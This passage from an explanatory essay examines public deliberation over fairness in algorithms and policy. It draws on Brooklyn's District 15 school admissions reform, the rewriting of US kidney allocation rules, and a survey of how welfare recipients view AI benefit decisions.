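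Gosciak and colleagues also recommend holding public meetings, whether one or hundreds, in which people deliberate. Federal agencies already invite written comments on proposed rules, but the people who send them never have to answer each other. Gosciak and colleagues would put the bankers' associations in the same room as community groups while the problem is still open. Following Forester, they would run the meetings as discussions rather than debates and leave time for informal contact that builds trust.

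The third recommendation is to listen critically and negotiate creatively. If a lender's expert says "trust me" or claims that counting rent payments is impossible, the data scientist would ask for evidence and consider what the expert's employer stands to lose. She would also look for a deal, such as the lender counting rent if the tenants' group accepts a single cut-off for all races. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that talks like these could have persuaded lenders and agencies to count rent sooner. They may be right, but the delay could also have happened because agencies understood the proposal and had little reason to hurry.

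Finally, they want practitioners to share long, lightly edited accounts of their own work. Forester advises asking "how" questions instead of "why" questions. A colleague who asks how the bank arrived at a 5% cut-off will probably hear what happened, while one who asks why it chose 5% is more likely to hear a justification.

Reflection and storytelling may make someone better at the job, but they cannot settle a dispute with people who are not present. Settling it depends on meetings and negotiation.

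### Brooklyn's District 15

The strongest case for public meetings comes from Brooklyn's District 15, where most middle schools selected students by measures such as grades, test scores and attendance. In 2017, about 56% of the district's middle school students came from lower-income families. But the news site City Limits reported that fewer than a third of students qualified for free or cheaper lunches at each of three majority-white schools, compared with nearly all students at two schools in Sunset Park.

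After years of pressure from local families, the city paid the planning firm WXY Studio $150,000 to run a public process. The organizers provided childcare, food, transit passes and translation at the workshops. A working group of parents, students, teachers, principals and local organizations then wrote 64 recommendations, and the city accepted all but four. Starting in 2019, the schools admitted applicants by lottery instead of screening them, with 52% of seats reserved for students who were low-income, homeless or learning English.

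WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024) reports that the district's middle schools fell from the second most economically segregated in the city to 19th of 32 by the 2022–23 school year. The district's elementary schools, which the plan did not cover, were still the most segregated in New York.

WXY was evaluating a process it had run itself, but independent economists also found a substantial change. *Selective Admissions and School Segregation* (Angrist and Idoux, 2021) compares District 15 with other districts, including District 3 in Manhattan, which kept its screens and reserved only a quarter of seats at some schools. *Economic and Racial Integration Through School Choice in New York City* (Margolis, Dench and Hashim, 2023) studies the same two districts. A team of MIT economists gives later estimates in the William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Segregation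 in New York City*.

| Reduction in segregation | District 15, economic | District 15, racial | District 3, economic | District 3, racial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angrist and Idoux | 24% | 16% | 9% | None |
| William T. Grant Foundation | 30% | 13% | 8% | None |
| Margolis and colleagues | 55% | 38% | Not significant | Not significant |

The estimates differ mainly because Angrist and Idoux counted the families who left the public schools. The share of higher-income students in District 15 who went to middle schools outside the public system rose from 17% before the plan to about 25% afterward. They calculated that these departures halved the plan's effect. Families who lose the argument at a public meeting can still move their children to private schools if they can afford it.

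This is good evidence that the new admissions rule worked, but weaker evidence that the workshops were responsible, because the city might have adopted the same rule without them. Two other episodes in New York help to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the workshops.

Because the usual grades and test scores were no longer reliable during the pandemic, the city dropped academic screens at every middle school without holding workshops first. According to Chalkbeat's *Big changes to this year's middle school admissions process*, the share of offers going to low-income students at the 50 most selective programs rose from 41% to 48%. An integration expert told Chalkbeat that the change was modest partly because lotteries without reserved seats tend to have little effect, and partly because many families did not know that schools once closed to them had opened up. A city can therefore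 abolish screens without deliberating, but District 15's process also produced the reserved seats, and families may have learned about those seats through it. Angrist and Idoux found that the two districts' reforms would have been only a third as effective if families had kept applying to the same schools.

In 2022 the city let middle schools screen applicants again, but Chalkbeat's *NYC middle schools bring back selective admissions, but to far fewer campuses* (2022) reports that far fewer schools did so. District 15 was still running its lottery when WXY published its evaluation two years later. A rule may last longer if people helped write it, but District 15 also had more support for integration from the start.

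The other episode shows how much that early support may have mattered. In Queens, the city hired WXY to run a similar process for District 28, where no school reflected the district's mix of Asian, Hispanic, Black and white students. Many parents came to meetings to oppose the plan before it had been written. One accused the city of hiding a busing scheme behind "false community involvement". Chalkbeat's *After parent opposition, Queens integration plans are delayed* (2020) reports that the city postponed the workshops before they began, and that few of the people heard so far had come from the district's large Hispanic and Black communities. Griffin's *Facing Backlash, School District 28 Integration Plan Extended 6 Months* (2020) reports that later that month the city extended the planning to December 2020 and added meetings at every elementary and middle school. Schools closed for the pandemic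 a few weeks later.

Many families in District 28 also had more to lose, because most middle schools there admitted students by address and these families had chosen their homes with a school in mind. Still, the same firm was far less successful in a district where fewer people had already been asking for a plan. The workshops in District 15 probably shaped the details of a reform that many residents wanted, and made it easier for the city to approve. They did not persuade everyone, and one father in the district complained in the magazine Reason that under the new system a student's performance "no longer matters".

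### Who gets a kidney

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, and software ranks them whenever a donated one becomes available. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, officials and data analysts rewrote the ranking rules between about 2004 and 2014. These rules were separate from the kidney function equation.

The first proposal was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. Suppose there are ten kidneys, ten younger patients who would each gain 20 years, and ten older patients who would each gain eight. The proposal would give all ten kidneys to the younger patients, for a total gain of 200 years. If the network instead reserved the two best kidneys for younger patients and divided the other eight equally, six younger and four older patients would get transplants. The total gain would be 152 years, so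 giving older patients a chance would mean 48 fewer years of life gained.

In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that people at public meetings found the first proposal for allocating kidneys unfair because it would have shut out many older patients. It could also have penalized people for having had poor medical care earlier in life. No calculation can show whether these harms are too great. The transplant network settled on a compromise in which the youngest and healthiest kidneys go to the youngest and healthiest patients, and everyone on the list keeps some chance of a transplant.

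The meetings probably contributed to this result, but so did the law. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes an intermediate proposal that would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that this violated the Age Discrimination Act. A patient with an inherited kidney disease also objected on moral grounds, arguing that the emphasis on youth penalized people who had looked after their kidneys and so needed a transplant later. It is hard to know whether that argument would have prevailed without the government's objection. Robinson's early research also relied partly on interviews with participants, including the surgeon who chaired the committee, and they may remember the process as more open than a disappointed patient would.

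The kidney network had some advantages over a school district. Every available kidney had to go to somebody, so nobody could win by delaying the decision forever. People who disliked the result also found it harder to go elsewhere, though wealthy patients could join waiting lists in several regions. Participants argued from the same figures because experts published forecasts of each proposal's effects. A separate organization, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, still analyzes the results.

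Even so, ten years of public argument left some unfair rules in place. The kidney function equation included a race multiplier until 2022. Participants paid little attention to the regional boundaries that gave local patients priority, although waiting times could be 20 times longer in one region than in another. Those boundaries changed after a New York woman who urgently needed a lung sued in 2017. She pointed out that a lung from just across the river in New Jersey would go to a New Jersey patient who needed it less.

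An earlier experiment with kidney patients had gone worse. In the early 1960s, the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner had four dialysis machines and far more patients than he could treat. He thought doctors had no special authority to decide which of them should live, so a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose from anonymous files. The public was appalled. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favored men who supported families, and one critic wrote that the region was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The backlash ended the committee. About a decade later, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it, which ended the dispute more completely than deliberation could have. Congress could not solve the shortage of kidneys for transplant in the same way, because it could not buy more of them.

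### A project with few opponents

Gosciak and colleagues' third case concerns feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Activists in many countries keep their own records of these killings because governments fail to. To find cases, they read many news reports of violence. Researchers interviewed the activists, then worked with them to build a model that picks out relevant articles and sends them by email.

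The activists influenced what the model does. They wanted to honor each of the dead as a person and distrusted rigid definitions of feminicide, so automatic counting would have been wrong for them. The researchers automated only the search for cases, and the activists still decide which killings to record. This is a good example of creative negotiation, and of users improving the problem formulation before anyone has built the wrong system.

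Gosciak and colleagues chose partners who already shared their values, so their work does not test whether deliberation can settle disputes about fairness. They acknowledge this and suggest that a critical pragmatist might have brought in news organizations or governments, which could have caused more conflict. A police ministry that disputed the activists' figures would have been much harder to work with than the activists were.

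### Who takes part and who decides

Critics of this kind of planning argue that a consensus can hide differences in power. If a bank can walk out of a meeting, a tenants' group may accept a poor offer because the alternative is nothing, and the minutes will record an agreement. Critics also doubt that planners are as neutral and benevolent as the theory assumes, or that agreement is always desirable. Forester tells planners to watch for powerful people who distort information, so the criticism about power applies less to him than to most, but a planner who spots the distortion still can't stop the bank from leaving.

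Participation is also unequal. Gosciak and colleagues cite research showing that people with more money and education tend to participate more. Childcare and translation help, which is why District 15 paid for them. But five years later, WXY found that awareness of the plan still varied among communities, even among the families for whom the schools had reserved seats.

Organizations may also consult people without intending to change anything. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed participatory AI projects in 2023 and found that most merely consulted people, typically through interviews or group discussions. Mona Sloane and colleagues have warned that participation can be extractive, meaning that developers take people's time and ideas but keep control. Gosciak and colleagues share these concerns and think open, two-way meetings would be better than interviews. However, such meetings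 wouldn't by themselves move the bank up Arnstein's ladder, because it could hold one every week and still set the cut-off alone.

Private companies have little reason to give up that control. Gosciak and colleagues expect their recommendations to work best where people already want a fairer system but disagree about how to get one. That excludes some of the worst cases. An employer that uses a hiring test because it is cheap has no dispute it wants to resolve, so a law would probably have to force it to take part in deliberation.

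The best reply to these objections is that the usual alternative is a private conversation between fewer people. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed models for governments in five countries. One was a contractor who had made a risk score for gang members and knife crime for a big-city police department. He or she would build the model with and without sensitive variables, compare how well each version predicted, and let the police choose. This was a negotiation about fairness with clear options, but the people who would be scored were not there.

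### What benefit recipients think of AI decisions

A survey of people in the United States and Britain suggests that officials cannot make up for people's absence from public deliberation by imagining what those people would say. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes the study, in which researchers asked more than 3,200 people how they wanted a government to decide claims for welfare benefits. Respondents could choose a human official and a longer wait, such as eight weeks, or a faster decision by AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection.

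Many people would accept slightly more errors for a faster answer, but people receiving benefits were significantly more reluctant. Each group also guessed what the other would choose. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even in the British part of the study, where they were paid for accurate guesses. Recipients guessed the other group's choices more accurately.

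A poll or a referendum could therefore mislead a government. About 20% of the American sample received benefits. If 60% of non-recipients but only 30% of recipients would accept the AI system, overall acceptance would be 54%. A minister could then truthfully say that most citizens approved of the system, even though 70% of recipients did not.

Telling some respondents that they could appeal an AI decision to a human official raised their trust only slightly. People still need appeals to correct mistakes, but this result suggests that a government can't win over recipients just by adding a right of appeal to a system they did not want.

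The researchers call for governments to include vulnerable groups when they design these systems. Their survey supports asking recipients directly. It can't show that deliberation would produce agreement, because the respondents answered hypothetical questions and never talked to each other. Discussion might have made recipients more willing to accept AI, or it might have persuaded everyone else to reject it.

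### What would count as success

Robinson thinks critics expect too much of deliberation. He describes a democratic success as a "mutually tolerable compromise" that people can live with until they return to improve it. By that standard, the kidney rules succeeded even though nobody got exactly what they wanted. District 15 mostly succeeded too, though families who moved their children to private schools evidently did not find the compromise tolerable. This standard resembles Lindblom's in requiring people to agree on a policy but not on the values behind it.

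Robinson also warns that careful work on an algorithm can narrow people's attention. The kidney debate was about how to rank patients on the list, but hospitals decide who gets onto it. Regulators can shut down a transplant center if too many of its operations fail, so surgeons have a reason to turn away patients who live alone or can't easily travel to checkups. Robinson cites Eubanks's similar point about Los Angeles, where an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing while the city had far too little of it. A public meeting about the ranking could be open, well attended and fair to everyone present, and most homeless people would still have no housing. Whoever sets the agenda can prevent this narrow focus by letting people question the housing supply as well as the ranking.

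The evidence that deliberation causes better decisions is still weak. Long public processes tend to happen where people already want change, and researchers are more likely to write about the ones that end well. None of the three cases concerns a risk score used by a court, a bank or a welfare office, where one side may regard the other as a danger or a cheat. New York could run a fairly good test by choosing at random which school districts hold workshops first. Researchers would then compare the admissions rules the districts adopted and how long those rules lasted. They should also ask the parents who lost the argument whether they thought they got a fair hearing.
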